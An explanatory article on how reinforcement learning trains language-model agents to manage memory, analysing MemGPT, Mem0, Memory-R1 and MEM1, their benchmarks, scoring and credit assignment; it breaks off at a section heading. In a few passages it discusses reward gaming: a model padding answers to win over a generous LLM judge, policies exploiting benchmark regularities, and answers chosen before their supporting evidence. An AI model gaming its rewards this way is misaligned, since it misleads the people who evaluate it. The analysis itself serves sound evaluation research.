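# What language-model agents learn when reinforcement learning trains them to manage memory

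## How reinforcement learning trains an agent to manage memory

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model writes text or calls a tool such as a search engine, software carries out the call and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there. An agent researching a hard question may repeat this loop dozens of times, and a chat assistant may talk with one person for months. The agent eventually needs something from early on that may no longer be in the model's input. In this field, memory means whatever the agent has kept from its past in a form it can still use.

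Since mid-2025, several research groups have used reinforcement learning to train agents to manage their memory. In this method, a model attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever the high-scoring attempts contained. In the purest version, nobody shows the model an example of good notes, so some of the habits it learns may be strategies that no designer wrote down. This makes the habits interesting, but it is hard to tell where they came from. The agent's notes look much the same whether a habit comes from the software around the model, its instructions, a bonus in the scoring, or the model as it was before training. Most of the published results come from open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, so they are a weak guide to the strongest commercial systems.

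### When the history outgrows the window

A model can read only a limited span of text at one time. This span is its context window, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) lists the windows of common models as of January 2024. The first Llama model had room for 2,000 tokens, which the paper estimates is about 20 chat messages, and GPT-4 Turbo had room for 128,000. By April 2025, according to *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a window of 200,000 tokens and Google's Gemini had one of at least 10 million.

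Chhikara and colleagues argue that larger context windows "merely delay" the problem. A conversation that runs for months will outgrow any fixed limit, and its useful parts become hard to find long before that. In their example, a user mentions being vegetarian, spends hours on programming questions, and then asks what to have for dinner. Thousands of tokens about code now separate the one relevant sentence from the question, and models make poorer use of text that lies far back in the window.

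Managing memory can also reduce computation. Packer and colleagues point out that the computation needed for self-attention, the mechanism by which a model relates every token to every other, grows with the square of the input's length. Chhikara and colleagues report that their memory system cut the slowest response times (the 95th percentile) by 91% and token costs by more than 90%, compared with feeding in the whole conversation. These are the developers' own figures. Still, efficiency looks like a stronger reason to manage memory than limited context size, because rereading a year of chat to find out that somebody doesn't eat chicken is wasteful however large context windows become.

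### Three forms of memory

In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer a notation that covers most kinds of agent memory. At each step the agent has a memory state. Formation turns new material into candidates for storage, evolution merges those candidates into the existing memory (resolving conflicts and dropping duplicates), and retrieval selects what the model reads before it acts. The systems discussed here differ mainly in how much of this work the model does itself.

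A memory bank stores separate text entries outside the context window, and software searches it when a question arrives. The model changes the bank through memory operations. Chhikara and colleagues use four: add a new entry, update an existing one with further detail, delete one that new information contradicts, or leave the bank unchanged. Memory-R1, a trained system, uses the same four. A bank can grow very large, but the model sees an entry only after a search retrieves it. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes "memory blindness", in which an agent has archived a critical fact but does not know it exists.

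An overwrite memory is a fixed-size block of notes that the model rewrites in full after each new piece of input. MemAgent uses this kind of memory. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe the trained model as deciding at each segment of text what to retain and what to overwrite. Formation and evolution happen in the same step, and retrieval is unnecessary because the whole block is always in view. The danger is that each rewrite can drop a fact, which then cannot be recovered. If a fact has a 99% chance of surviving any one rewrite, it has about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred.

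With a summarised history, the agent works normally and lets its past pile up in the window until something triggers a summary, which then replaces the older turns. Some coding agents work this way. The agent keeps full detail for a while and then loses most of it at once, so a lot depends on when the cut comes and who chooses the moment. (MEM1, which carries a single block of text from turn to turn, is closer to an overwrite memory.)

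### Memory by instruction: MemGPT and Mem0

None of these forms requires training. The best-known early systems simply told a capable model what to do.

MemGPT, from the University of California, Berkeley, borrowed the idea of virtual memory from operating systems, which move data between fast memory and disk. It illustrates what researchers call a harness, the software around the model that controls what the model sees, what is removed and when the model must act. When the text in the context window passes a warning level (Packer and colleagues suggest 70% of capacity), the harness inserts a message warning that text will soon be removed, and the model can save information by calling a function. At a higher level, such as 100%, the harness evicts a batch of old messages, perhaps half a window's worth, and generates a new summary from the old summary and the evicted text. The evicted messages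 stay in a searchable database. The model chooses which facts to save, guided by system instructions that describe each storage tier and its use, while the harness controls the timing.

With MemGPT, GPT-4's accuracy on questions about earlier chat sessions rose from 32.1% to 92.5%. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the model's memory decisions, because MemGPT could search the full transcript while plain GPT-4 saw only a lossy summary. But it shows that a model with good instructions can manage memory usefully without being trained to do so, and any claim about what training added must be judged against that baseline.

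Mem0 (April 2025) applied the same approach to a memory bank. One model call extracts facts from the latest pair of messages, the software fetches the ten most similar stored entries, and GPT-4o-mini chooses an operation for each fact. Chhikara and colleagues do no training and rely on the model's general reasoning to make that choice.

In *Memory-R1*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025) object that such systems choose operations "without any learning signal tied to correctness". If the model deletes an entry and later fails a question that required it, nothing about the model changes, so it will make the same mistake again. Yan and colleagues consider it impractical to label every operation so that the model can be trained on correct examples. A more basic problem is that whether a note was worth writing often depends on a question that nobody has asked yet. It is much easier to score the model's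 answer once the question has been asked.

### How researchers test memory

Conversation benchmarks test agents with questions about long chats. LoCoMo, the most important one for the early trained systems, has ten conversations between pairs of people, spread over many sessions. Chhikara and colleagues put the average at about 600 turns and 26,000 tokens, with some 200 questions per conversation. Yan and colleagues repeat that length in their main text but give 300 turns and 9,000 tokens in an appendix. Some questions need a single fact, some need several facts combined, some depend on when things happened, and others are open-domain.

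A conversation of 26,000 tokens would fit into a 128,000-token window nearly five times over. LoCoMo therefore measures how well an agent copes after the designers take the transcript away, which is reasonable to measure but slightly different from what an agent does when it runs out of room. Both teams also left out LoCoMo's unanswerable questions because they lacked reference answers, so their scores don't reflect whether an agent admits ignorance. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), LongMemEval, another conversation benchmark, does test whether an agent can refuse to answer, along with information extraction, reasoning about time and updating of knowledge.

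The other family of tests uses long documents or web searches. Packer and colleagues ran early versions, in which MemGPT answered questions over large document collections or found a value by following several linked lookups. They had in mind practical cases such as company annual reports, which can exceed a million tokens. Researchers can make these tasks about as long as they like. A web-search agent has the question before it opens the first page, so it can keep whatever seems relevant, whereas an agent taking notes on a chat usually has to guess what somebody will ask. A storage habit that makes sense in one setting may therefore be useless in the other.

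The next step is to score the agent's answers. Exact match gives 1 if the answer equals the reference answer after normalisation (which removes small differences such as capital letters) and 0 otherwise. It is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it gives 0 to a correct answer in a full sentence if the reference is a single word. Scores based on word overlap are more lenient, sometimes far too lenient. Chhikara and colleagues give the example of a reference answer "Alice was born in March" and a generated answer "Alice is born in July". Three of the five words match, so the generated answer gets an F1 score (a standard measure of overlap) of 0.6, even though it gets the month, the only important word, wrong.

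Their remedy is an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the question, the reference and the answer and gives a verdict. Judges should catch the July error more often than word counting does, but much depends on their instructions. The judge prompt that Yan and colleagues print calls for generous grading and accepts an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic" as the reference. "July" arguably meets that standard, since it touches on the topic of Alice's birth month. Verdicts also vary from run to run, so Chhikara and colleagues ran their evaluation ten times and averaged the results.

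### Outcome reward and GRPO

Any of these scores can also serve as a training signal. An outcome reward is a score for the final answer or result alone, and a process reward is a score for an intermediate step, such as one memory write. Yan and colleagues, for instance, use exact match on the final answer as their outcome reward. Training also requires a rule for changing the model's behaviour based on the scores. The usual one in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems.

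GRPO compares a model with itself. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets an advantage, a number for how much better it did than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all the rewards in the group. If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The successful attempt's advantage is therefore 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempt and lowers the probability of the tokens in the others, in proportion to these advantages.

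An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how well an attempt will go and measures the advantage against that prediction. GRPO is popular largely because it doesn't need this second network, which is typically as big as the model itself.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation makes advantages larger when nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed. A lone success among four attempts gets an advantage of 1.73, and one among 64, the group size used in *DeepSeekMath*, gets about 7.9. On a very hard question, a lone success may well be a lucky guess, yet GRPO reinforces it more strongly than anything else in training. If all attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the agent learns nothing from the group.

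Two mechanisms limit how much training changes the model. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability far in a single update. A penalty (the KL term) discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy, typically the model from before this training, so some resemblance between an agent's trained habits and its old ones is by design.

### One advantage for every note

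GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in an attempt. This matters little for a short answer but a good deal for an agent that takes notes. In an invented example, an agent reads a long chat with Priya and writes two notes, and the harness then removes the chat. The question is in which month Priya will have her surgery, and the reference answer is "March".

| Attempt | Notes | Final answer | Exact match | Advantage |
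|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Surgery is in March; sofa is green | March | 1 | 1.73 |
| B | Priya is nervous about surgery; sofa is green | April | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | Surgery is in March; her brother called | She is having it in March | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | Sofa is green; her brother called | Unknown | 0 | −0.58 |

In attempt A, the note about the sofa receives 1.73, the same as the note that held the answer. In attempt C, the model wrote the right note but phrased its answer too fully for exact match, so training makes that note less likely. Adding up each note's values over the group roughly estimates the net effect, though the real update also depends on how probable each token was to begin with. The total is about 1.15 for the surgery date and 0.58 for the sofa, so this group would push the model to record the month of the surgery and, about half as strongly, the colour of the sofa.

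Over thousands of questions, much of this misplaced credit averages out. Notes about sofas will appear in losing attempts about as often as in winning ones, so their credit will drift towards zero. That takes a lot of data, though, and a useless habit that tends to occur alongside a useful one can persist for a long time. An odd pattern in a trained agent's notes may therefore be a useful strategy, or it may be a habit that earned credit by coincidence.

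Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested how much a model loses on mathematics when every token in a solution gets the same credit. They masked each token in turn, measured how far the model's final answer shifted, and moved credit towards the tokens that made a difference. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average over five benchmarks rose from 51.3 under standard GRPO to 53.7. Weighting the tokens at random gave 51.1, almost the same as standard GRPO, so uniform credit evidently trains a model tolerably well, and better credit adds a modest improvement.

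Memory probably makes credit assignment harder. A mathematics solution is one continuous text, but an agent that rewrites its notes or summarises its history produces an attempt in segments, each from a separate model call with a different prompt. Only the last segment contains the final answer. The simplest way to train all the segments is advantage broadcasting, which computes one advantage from the final answer and gives it to every segment. A note written on page 3 of a document then receives the same advantage as an answer given after page 300. Zhang and colleagues, writing about long chains of tool calls, call finer credit assignment "a critical and largely unsolved problem".

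Process rewards are one solution. In *DeepSeekMath*, scoring each reasoning step worked better than scoring only the outcome in a comparison on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. But someone has to define a good step. For memory, that means building a designer's opinion of good notes into the score, which makes it harder to conclude that the agent learned how to take notes on its own.

### What counts as an unspecified strategy

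An unspecified strategy, as the term is used from here on, is a regular pattern of storing or discarding that survives four questions:

1. Did the harness force the behaviour?
2. Did the prompt ask for it?
3. Did a reward term pay for it?
4. Did the untrained model already do it?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, the pattern could be explained without the agent having discovered anything during training. For example, a hypothetical agent stores facts from months of chat in a memory bank. After training, 90 of every 100 notes it writes contain a date, and its developers announce that it has learned to track time.

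The model might not be adding the dates itself. In the answering prompt that Yan and colleagues published, every stored memory begins with a time and date. If software adds these, the model hasn't learned to do so. Checking the code would show whether the software or the model adds them.

Instructions are nearly as easy to check if the developers publish them. The same prompt tells the answering model to pay special attention to timestamps and to convert phrases like "last year" into actual dates. An agent with a similar line in its note-taking instructions is following them when it dates its notes. Worked examples in a prompt also count as instructions, because a model that sees dated notes tends to date its own. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a vague request to keep "important details" counts.

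A bonus for each dated note would also rule out dating notes as an unspecified strategy. Under an outcome reward, the habit can still qualify, even if many training questions ask when something happened. Dated notes help the agent answer those questions correctly and earn reward, but nobody specified the dates, and the agent could have found another way. With so many such questions, though, the habit is not very surprising.

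The remaining possibility, that the model already dated its notes before reinforcement learning, needs an experiment. The developers should run the untrained model in the same harness, with the same prompt and chats, and count how many of its notes carry dates. If 85 out of 100 do, training refined an existing habit, but if only 20 do, training changed the behaviour.

There is some reason to expect that trained agents will often show habits the model had before training. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning made a 7-billion-parameter model's most common answer among several samples right more often, but it did not improve the chance that at least one sample was right. Training seemed to promote good answers that the model could already produce. This result comes from one model on mathematics in 2024 and may not carry over to agents with tools. Zhang and colleagues cite a theoretical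 argument by Lin and Xu that tool use lets a model go beyond what reinforcement learning on pure text can reach, and a memory bank is a tool of sorts.

If the date-keeping agent meets all four criteria, the habit is real and training produced it, but the dates may still not help the agent answer questions. To find out, its developers would have to remove the dates from the stored notes, ask the questions again, and see whether the answers get worse.

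## How Memory-R1 learned to edit a list of facts

Memory-R1 keeps Mem0's memory bank and its four operations, and trains the model that chooses among them. Researchers at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich and three other universities released it in August 2025, and a revised paper followed at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. Yan and colleagues call it the first reinforcement-learning framework for language models with an external memory. It is also one of the easiest systems to inspect, because the memory is a plain list of sentences and every change to it has a label.

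The system has two trained parts, a memory manager that edits the list and an answering model that reads from it. The main experiments use two small open models, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### From a remark to an entry

As in Mem0, a language model first extracts short statements from the conversation, and software fetches related entries from the bank. The manager reads each new statement next to those entries and picks ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NOOP (no change). Yan and colleagues write this as

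$$(o, m') \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \mathcal{M}_{\text{old}})$$

Here $x$ is the extracted statement and $\mathcal{M}_{\text{old}}$ holds the existing entries. The manager $\pi_\theta$ outputs an operation $o$ and the text $m'$ that goes into the bank.

Reinforcement learning adjusts only this choice and this text. Extraction happens earlier, and the manager never receives a remark that the extractor leaves out. Much of the decision about what to remember is therefore made before the trained model runs.

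The formula allows one operation per statement, but the prompt requires the manager to return the list with a label on every entry, so a single reply can change several entries. The revised paper's pseudocode is imprecise about how to apply these changes. Taken literally, DELETE removes every entry the search returned, and UPDATE adds a merged entry without removing the old ones. The August 2025 pseudocode changes one entry at a time, which fits the prompt better because the prompt requires an updated entry to keep its ID.

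For each question asked after the conversation ends, software fetches the 30 most relevant entries for each of the two speakers, and the answering model uses those 60 entries to respond.

### A reward for a single edit

Yan and colleagues train the manager and the answering model separately, freezing the answering model while the manager learns. The manager edits the memory bank, the frozen model answers a question from the edited bank, and the manager's reward is the exact-match score of that answer. If both models changed at once, nobody could tell which one had caused an improvement in the score.

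In training, the manager edits a memory bank that GPT-4o-mini has built. For each turn of the conversation, GPT-4o-mini builds a bank from the preceding turns (24 of them according to the paper's text, 50 according to its pseudocode). A training example consists of that bank, the current turn, and any questions linked to the turn. GRPO then samples several edits from the same starting point and compares how well each one helps answer the linked questions.

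This arrangement avoids much of the difficulty of assigning credit in long attempts. All the edits in a group start from an identical bank, so differences in reward come from the edits themselves or from luck in the answering. But training doesn't expose the manager to the later effects of its own edits, so an edit that does its damage later goes unpenalised. At test time, the manager builds a bank from nothing over hundreds of turns, and a clumsy merge in the first session may spoil an answer about the tenth. *Memory-R2* (2026), which presents a successor system, criticises Memory-R1 for not addressing credit across sessions.

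Each training question concerns the turn that the manager has just read, which Yan and colleagues describe as containing information relevant to later questions. So training mostly rewards getting the newest fact into the bank in a usable form. It does little to discourage storing trivia, and deleting an old fact lowers the reward only if answering the linked question depends on that fact.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a man with one dog adopts another, and the question is how many dogs he has. The manager samples four edits:

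| Edit | Bank afterwards | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge the new dog into the old entry | One entry, both dogs | Two | 1 | +1 |
| Add a separate entry | Two entries, one dog each | Two | 1 | +1 |
| Delete the old entry and add a new one | One entry, new dog only | One | 0 | −1 |
| Leave the bank unchanged | One entry, old dog only | One | 0 | −1 |

The reward discourages deleting the old dog's entry or ignoring the new dog, but merging both dogs into one entry earns the same advantage as adding a second entry. The answering model has room for 60 entries, so an extra one about a dog does little harm. If a trained manager prefers merging, something other than the reward probably caused that preference.

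The training set is also very small. Yan and colleagues use one of LoCoMo's ten conversations for training (152 questions), one for validation (81) and eight for testing (1,307). They present this as a strength, and needing so little training data is an advantage. But with so little data, it seems more likely that training adjusted how the model applies skills it already had than that it taught the model much about conversations in general.

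### Two dogs and an allergy

In the best-known example of what the manager learned, a man called Andrew tells his friend Audrey that he has named his new dog Scout. The bank already has two entries about his first dog, Buddy. One covers Buddy's adoption from a shelter and the reason for his name, and the other records that Andrew enjoys their walks. The untrained manager deletes both and adds an entry about Scout, which leaves no record of Buddy. The trained manager issues one UPDATE, which extends the adoption entry to say that Andrew later adopted another dog, Scout.

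The trained edit is clearly better, but its merged entry leaves out why Andrew chose the name. The untrained manager's new entry included the reason, which was that Scout suited the dog's adventurous spirit. An agent working from these entries alone would answer a question about the name's origin better with the untrained manager's bank. This kind of loss could matter on LoCoMo, which includes many questions about small details.

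The manager's prompt already includes instructions for when to consolidate, although Yan and colleagues take the case as a sign that training teaches the manager to do so. Under these instructions, which they adapted from earlier systems, the manager should update an entry when a new fact covers the same matter with different content, keep whichever version has more detail, and delete an entry when a new fact contradicts it. The prompt also includes worked examples, one of which poses much the same problem as the second dog. In that example, the bank records that the user really likes cheese pizza, a new fact says that the user loves chicken pizza, and the correct response is to update the cheese entry.

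The untrained manager misapplied its instructions. Adopting Scout does not contradict having adopted Buddy, so the rule for DELETE didn't apply. The trained manager followed the prompt's instructions and merged the two facts. Training may well have made an 8-billion-parameter model more reliable at following a long, complicated set of rules, which is useful. But merging fails the second of the four questions for identifying an unspecified strategy, because those instructions already included it.

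The instructions do leave room for a trained manager to discover a strategy of its own. In the example for DELETE, the bank holds "Loves cheese pizza" and the new fact is "Dislikes cheese pizza". As printed, the example deletes the old entry and stores nothing about the dislike, so a manager that copied it would keep no record of whether the user likes cheese pizza. If a trained manager instead recorded that the user had gone off cheese pizza, it would be departing from its instructions because the departure worked. That would be much better evidence of a discovered strategy than the example with the two dogs, but neither of the published manager cases shows it.

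In the other manager example, which is about a person's allergies, the trained manager again updates an existing entry. Yan and colleagues again count this as a success, although the updated entry repeats itself and lists cockroaches as reptiles.

Training could allow this kind of error because the reward depends only on the final answer, and an answering model can probably work out what somebody is allergic to from a garbled entry. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026), a survey of memory compression, notes more generally that final-answer rewards don't directly constrain whether a memory is faithful to its source, and that policies trained on them may exploit regularities in a benchmark. Calling a cockroach a reptile may not hurt a benchmark score, but it would be more of a problem in an assistant that passes its stored facts to other software or shows them to the person they describe.

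### How often does the manager merge?

Two cases can't establish a pattern. Evidence that training changed which operations the manager tends to choose would ideally include counts of each operation before and after training, on the same conversations. Yan and colleagues don't report these counts, so deletions may have fallen by half, or they may have hardly changed while the wording of entries improved.

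In a reimplementation for *Fortunate Recall* (2026) that used an untrained GPT-4.1-mini, updates made up 1.7% of operations and deletions 1.2%. If they are similarly rare for Memory-R1's manager, the case studies come from a small share of its operations, and the counts matter even more.

*AtomMem* (2026), which describes another memory agent trained with reinforcement learning, does track how often the agent used each operation during training. At first the agent mostly read from its memory and neglected to maintain it. Later, reading dropped sharply, while creating, updating and deleting all increased. Removing the update operation hurt performance substantially on every benchmark, but removing deletion made only a marginal difference. *AtomMem* suggests this is because the tasks mostly involve accumulating facts that don't conflict.

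LoCoMo has a similar limitation. According to *Hindsight Memory-PRM* (2026), it barely tests forgetting because it contains no facts that are later overturned and creates no need to keep the memory small. A manager could therefore do well on it without ever deleting anything.

This suggests a less interesting explanation for the two-dog example. The manager may have learned to recognize when a new fact complements an old one, or it may just have become less likely to delete entries. Either change would keep Buddy in the memory bank. A conversation in which somebody moves house or changes their mind about having children would help distinguish these explanations, because a manager that was only less likely to delete would leave the outdated fact in the bank. A comparison with a manager that can only add entries would also help, because it would show how much of the benefit comes from not deleting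 or overwriting facts. The published ablations (tests that remove or replace one component at a time) don't include this comparison.

### What the training was worth

The trained manager does produce a more useful bank, whatever its habits are. These are the judge scores on LoCoMo with LLaMA-3.1-8B:

| Version | Judge score |
|---|---|
| No training | 47.82 |
| Only the answering model trained (GRPO) | 52.87 |
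| Both trained with PPO | 57.54 |
| Imitation of GPT-5 | 58.76 |
| Only the manager trained (GRPO) | 59.91 |
| Both trained with GRPO | 62.74 |

Training only the manager adds about 12 points, with the same untrained model answering from the bank, and this is the strongest evidence in the paper that learning to edit helped. Training only the answering model adds about 5. (That figure comes from the 2025 version and also appears in the revised paper, but the revised paragraph on the answering model gives 62.74, which is the full system's score.) Mem0, with the same small model making its decisions, scores about 46, calculated from the 37% improvement that Yan and colleagues report. The pipeline without training scores 47.82, so the two untrained systems are nearly level, as expected given how much they share.

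The full system reaches an F1 score of 45.02 with GRPO and 41.05 with PPO. The paper's tables are more reliable than its prose for checking these figures, because the prose swaps F1 with BLEU-1, another measure of word overlap, in several places.

The comparison with imitation is the most informative one for the question of discovery. The imitation version learns from examples produced by GPT-5, a far stronger model, instead of from rewards. It reaches 58.76, nearly three quarters of the way from no training to the full GRPO system. Reinforcement learning beats it by about 4 points with GRPO but falls about 1 point short on the judge score with PPO, so Yan and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning outperforms imitation holds on that score only for GRPO.

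With 1,307 test questions and scores near 60%, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a 1-point gap is effectively a tie. The 4-point lead is probably real, though two versions tested on one benchmark are limited evidence. Copying a model that had no training of this kind on LoCoMo's rewards achieved most of the improvement. Copying and reinforcement learning could still have produced different patterns of edits, which operation counts would also reveal. Reinforcement learning has the practical advantage of needing no examples from GPT-5, although it still relies on GPT-4o-mini to build the practice banks.

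The answering model reaches about the same final reward with PPO and GRPO, but gets there faster with GRPO. The 5-point difference in judge score is therefore a little surprising. It may be partly because the reward and the judge measure different things.

### Filtering sixty entries

The answering model receives 60 entries, most of them irrelevant to the question. Yan and colleagues train it to pick out the useful ones before answering, which they call memory distillation. With this step, the trained system's judge score rises from 60.14 to 62.74 and its F1 from 40.95 to 45.02.

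In an example from the Memory-R1 paper, the question is whether a man called John lives close to a beach or the mountains. The untrained model answers that he lives near mountains. The trained model first lists two memory entries, one about John photographing the beach as a child and one about a picture of his family at the beach. It then correctly answers "beach".

The prompt also includes an instruction to select entries, in a line marked "IMPORTANT". The untrained model skipped this step and the trained one did it, so, as with the dogs, training seems to have made a small model better at following its instructions. The selected entries are also weak evidence for the model's answer. Neither entry records where John lives, and people photograph beaches they don't live near. Perhaps the model drew a sensible inference from how often beaches come up. It may equally have chosen an answer first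 and then listed entries that fit it, since the reward depends only on the answer.

The two answers also differ in length, which affects the scores. The untrained model wrote a sentence and the trained model wrote one word. Exact match penalises full sentences, so training on it strongly encourages short answers. Brevity also raises F1 and BLEU-1, because extra words reduce the share of the answer that matches the reference. The prompt encourages brevity too, by asking for answers of fewer than five or six words.

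With PPO, training the answering model as well as the manager moved F1 and the judge score in opposite directions. Training only the manager gave an F1 of 32.55 and a judge score of 59.37. Training both raised F1 to 41.05 but lowered the judge score to 57.54. The added training therefore increased word overlap with the reference answers without increasing the share of answers judged correct.

### What happened when the judge gave the reward

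Yan and colleagues also tried replacing exact match with the judge's verdict as the reward for the answering model. With PPO, this raised the judge score from 57.54 to 63.58, slightly above the best judge score achieved with the exact-match reward, but lowered F1 from 41.05 to 33.69 and BLEU-1 from 32.91 to 23.36.

Training on the judge's verdict made the answers wordy. Asked whether John and James studied together, the model trained on exact match says "Yes". The model trained on the judge's verdict uses 22 words, mentions an online programming group that both men belonged to, and adds that the memories imply this. Yan and colleagues consider both answers correct and attribute the lower overlap scores to length. They kept exact match as their reward so that answer length would not affect comparisons with other systems.

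That was a reasonable decision, but it leaves open whether the judge-trained model's answers were more accurate or only longer. The judge is instructed to be generous to answers on the right topic, and a longer answer touches on more topics. A model rewarded by such a judge could learn to add related material to a guess until some part of it is marked correct, and it would look just like a model that had learned to explain its answers. To find out, someone would have to read a sample of the long answers or mark them with a stricter judge.

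The wordiness is in one respect a more striking result of training than the merging, because no reward term directly favored length. If the judge-trained model had the same prompt, it was also failing to follow a plain instruction to keep its answers short. It is unclear whether the untrained model was already this wordy. The wordiness of the answers is also not evidence about what the agent stores.

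### Where training did not help

Most of the results so far come from LLaMA. The revised paper's appendix also breaks down the scores for three sizes of Qwen on LoCoMo, and for both model families on LongMemEval, on which Memory-R1 had no training. Each cell gives F1 followed by the judge score:

| Benchmark and model | Untrained | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, Qwen 3B | 24.18 / 41.24 | 38.42 / 54.40 | 40.45 / 57.92 |
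| LoCoMo, Qwen 7B | 29.36 / 58.38 | 40.59 / 58.07 | 41.31 / 57.46 |
| LoCoMo, Qwen 14B | 36.91 / 50.80 | 44.26 / 65.26 | 44.40 / 63.50 |
| LongMemEval, LLaMA 8B | 31.3 / 44.2 | 43.6 / 55.2 | 45.2 / 55.4 |
| LongMemEval, Qwen 7B | 35.5 / 53.2 | 40.3 / 47.4 | 46.7 / 57.8 |

F1 rises in every row, but the judge score does not. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen on LoCoMo, the judge score falls from 58.38 to 58.07 with PPO and to 57.46 with GRPO, while F1 rises by about 12 points. The drops could easily be due to chance, so training probably did no harm, but there is no sign that it made the answers more accurate. The most likely explanation is that this model learned to phrase its answers in LoCoMo's style. The appendix contradicts the main text's claim that Memory-R1 consistently outperforms the base model at every size and on all three measures.

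Oddly, the judge scores the untrained 7B model well above the untrained 14B model (58.38 against 50.80), although the 7B model's F1 is much lower. The 7B model may give longer answers, and the generous judge may score them too highly. If so, its true accuracy before training was lower than 58.38, and training helped more than the judge score suggests. Conversely, the 14B model's surprisingly low starting score may understate its accuracy, in which case training helped it less than its large gain suggests. Settling this would require reading the answers.

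The results on LongMemEval are better in three of the four comparisons. With LLaMA, both algorithms raise the judge score by about 11 points, on a benchmark with different conversations and questions. Yan and colleagues used the benchmark's oracle version, which includes only the sessions that contain the evidence, so the agent avoids most of the irrelevant material that a memory system normally has to handle. Still, at least some of what the models learned from one LoCoMo conversation carried over to another benchmark.

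The exception is Qwen 7B with PPO, where the judge score falls from 53.2 to 47.4. Most of the decline comes from questions that require information from several sessions, which are the ones that most need a memory. The score on these drops from 54.9 to 36.1, but F1 rises slightly, from 30.2 to 32.4, so the overlap measure does not reveal the problem. With GRPO, the same model improves on them to 63.2, and LLaMA improves with either algorithm. The failure therefore seems specific to PPO with this model, and Yan and colleagues do not explain it.

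## How MEM1 learned to carry one running note

Memory-R1 edits a list of entries that can keep growing, whereas the agent in MEM1, released two months earlier in June 2025, carries one block of text from turn to turn. The harness deletes almost everything else the agent has read or written. *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) calls this block the internal state, and it holds the agent's reasoning as well as its notes.

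The agent is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. Questions in existing datasets rarely need more than two searches, so Zhou and colleagues made longer tasks by joining several questions from the standard datasets HotpotQA and Natural Questions into one request. They trained the agent on two questions at a time and tested it on up to 16. They also trained a separate version to find products in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

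### One turn of the loop

As an invented example, suppose the agent has two questions to answer: what country was the architect of the Sydney Opera House born in, and which river runs through Marie Curie's birthplace? On its first turn, it writes a short internal state (perhaps a plan to start with the opera house) and a search query. The harness runs the search and returns three passages, one of which names Jørn Utzon as the architect.

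On the second turn, the model reads the questions, its first state, its first query and the passages. It merges the useful parts into a new state (the architect is Utzon, his birthplace is still unknown, and there is nothing yet on Curie) and writes a new query. The harness then deletes the first state, the first query and the passages. On the third turn, the model sees only the questions, the second state, the second query and the new search result. The loop continues until the model answers or runs out of turns.

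If the second state had left out Utzon's name, the agent would have lost it. The agent could search for the name again, but that would use one of its turns, which are limited to 6 for tasks of up to four questions and 20 for longer ones. The harness includes the number of turns left with each search result, because an agent whose earlier context is repeatedly deleted has trouble knowing when to stop.

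### Training on a history with holes in it

The deletions complicate training. MEM1 uses PPO, which compares how probable each token is under the current model with how probable it was under the model that wrote it:

$$\rho_k(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_k \mid s_k)}$$

Here $a_k$ is a token and $s_k$ is the text in the model's context when it generated that token. For an ordinary agent, $s_k$ is everything that came before, so one pass over the transcript gives every ratio. For MEM1, a pass over the full transcript would include passages that the harness had already deleted, so the probabilities would be based on a context the agent never had.

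Zhou and colleagues join all the turns into one sequence and add an attention mask, which determines which earlier tokens each token can use. The mask blocks whatever the harness had deleted by that point. For instance, when the model scores the third internal state, it can use the questions and the second turn's state, query and result, but nothing from the first turn. Another mask excludes the search results from the update because the agent didn't write them.

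This reproduces which text the agent could see, but not the exact position of each token, which a language model also uses. When the agent writes a new state, it comes after the old state, query and result, but when the agent reads it on the next turn, it comes directly after the questions. An exact reconstruction would need two copies of every state, which would slow training, so Zhou and colleagues keep one. They compare the effect to adding white space and report no significant impact on their results.

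In *MemOPD*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured errors of this kind on 12,083 tokens written by an agent with MEM1-style memory. They scored the tokens with an unchanged model, so every ratio should have been 1. Wrong positions alone changed the model's top prediction for 260 tokens and pushed 4.97% of the ratios outside PPO's clipping range. Scoring the tokens against the full history changed 651 predictions and pushed 13.29% of the ratios out of range. A mask like MEM1's therefore seems to remove most of the error, though the remainder is larger than the comparison with white space suggests. They tested the shortcut in general, not MEM1's own code, and a few misjudged ratios don't necessarily make a worse agent.

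Unlike GRPO, PPO can assign different advantages to a note from the second turn and to the final answer. Zhou and colleagues chose PPO for this reason and found it made training more stable. But the only external feedback arrives at the end, and PPO's second network has to use that feedback to learn which notes were promising.

### Who keeps the memory small?

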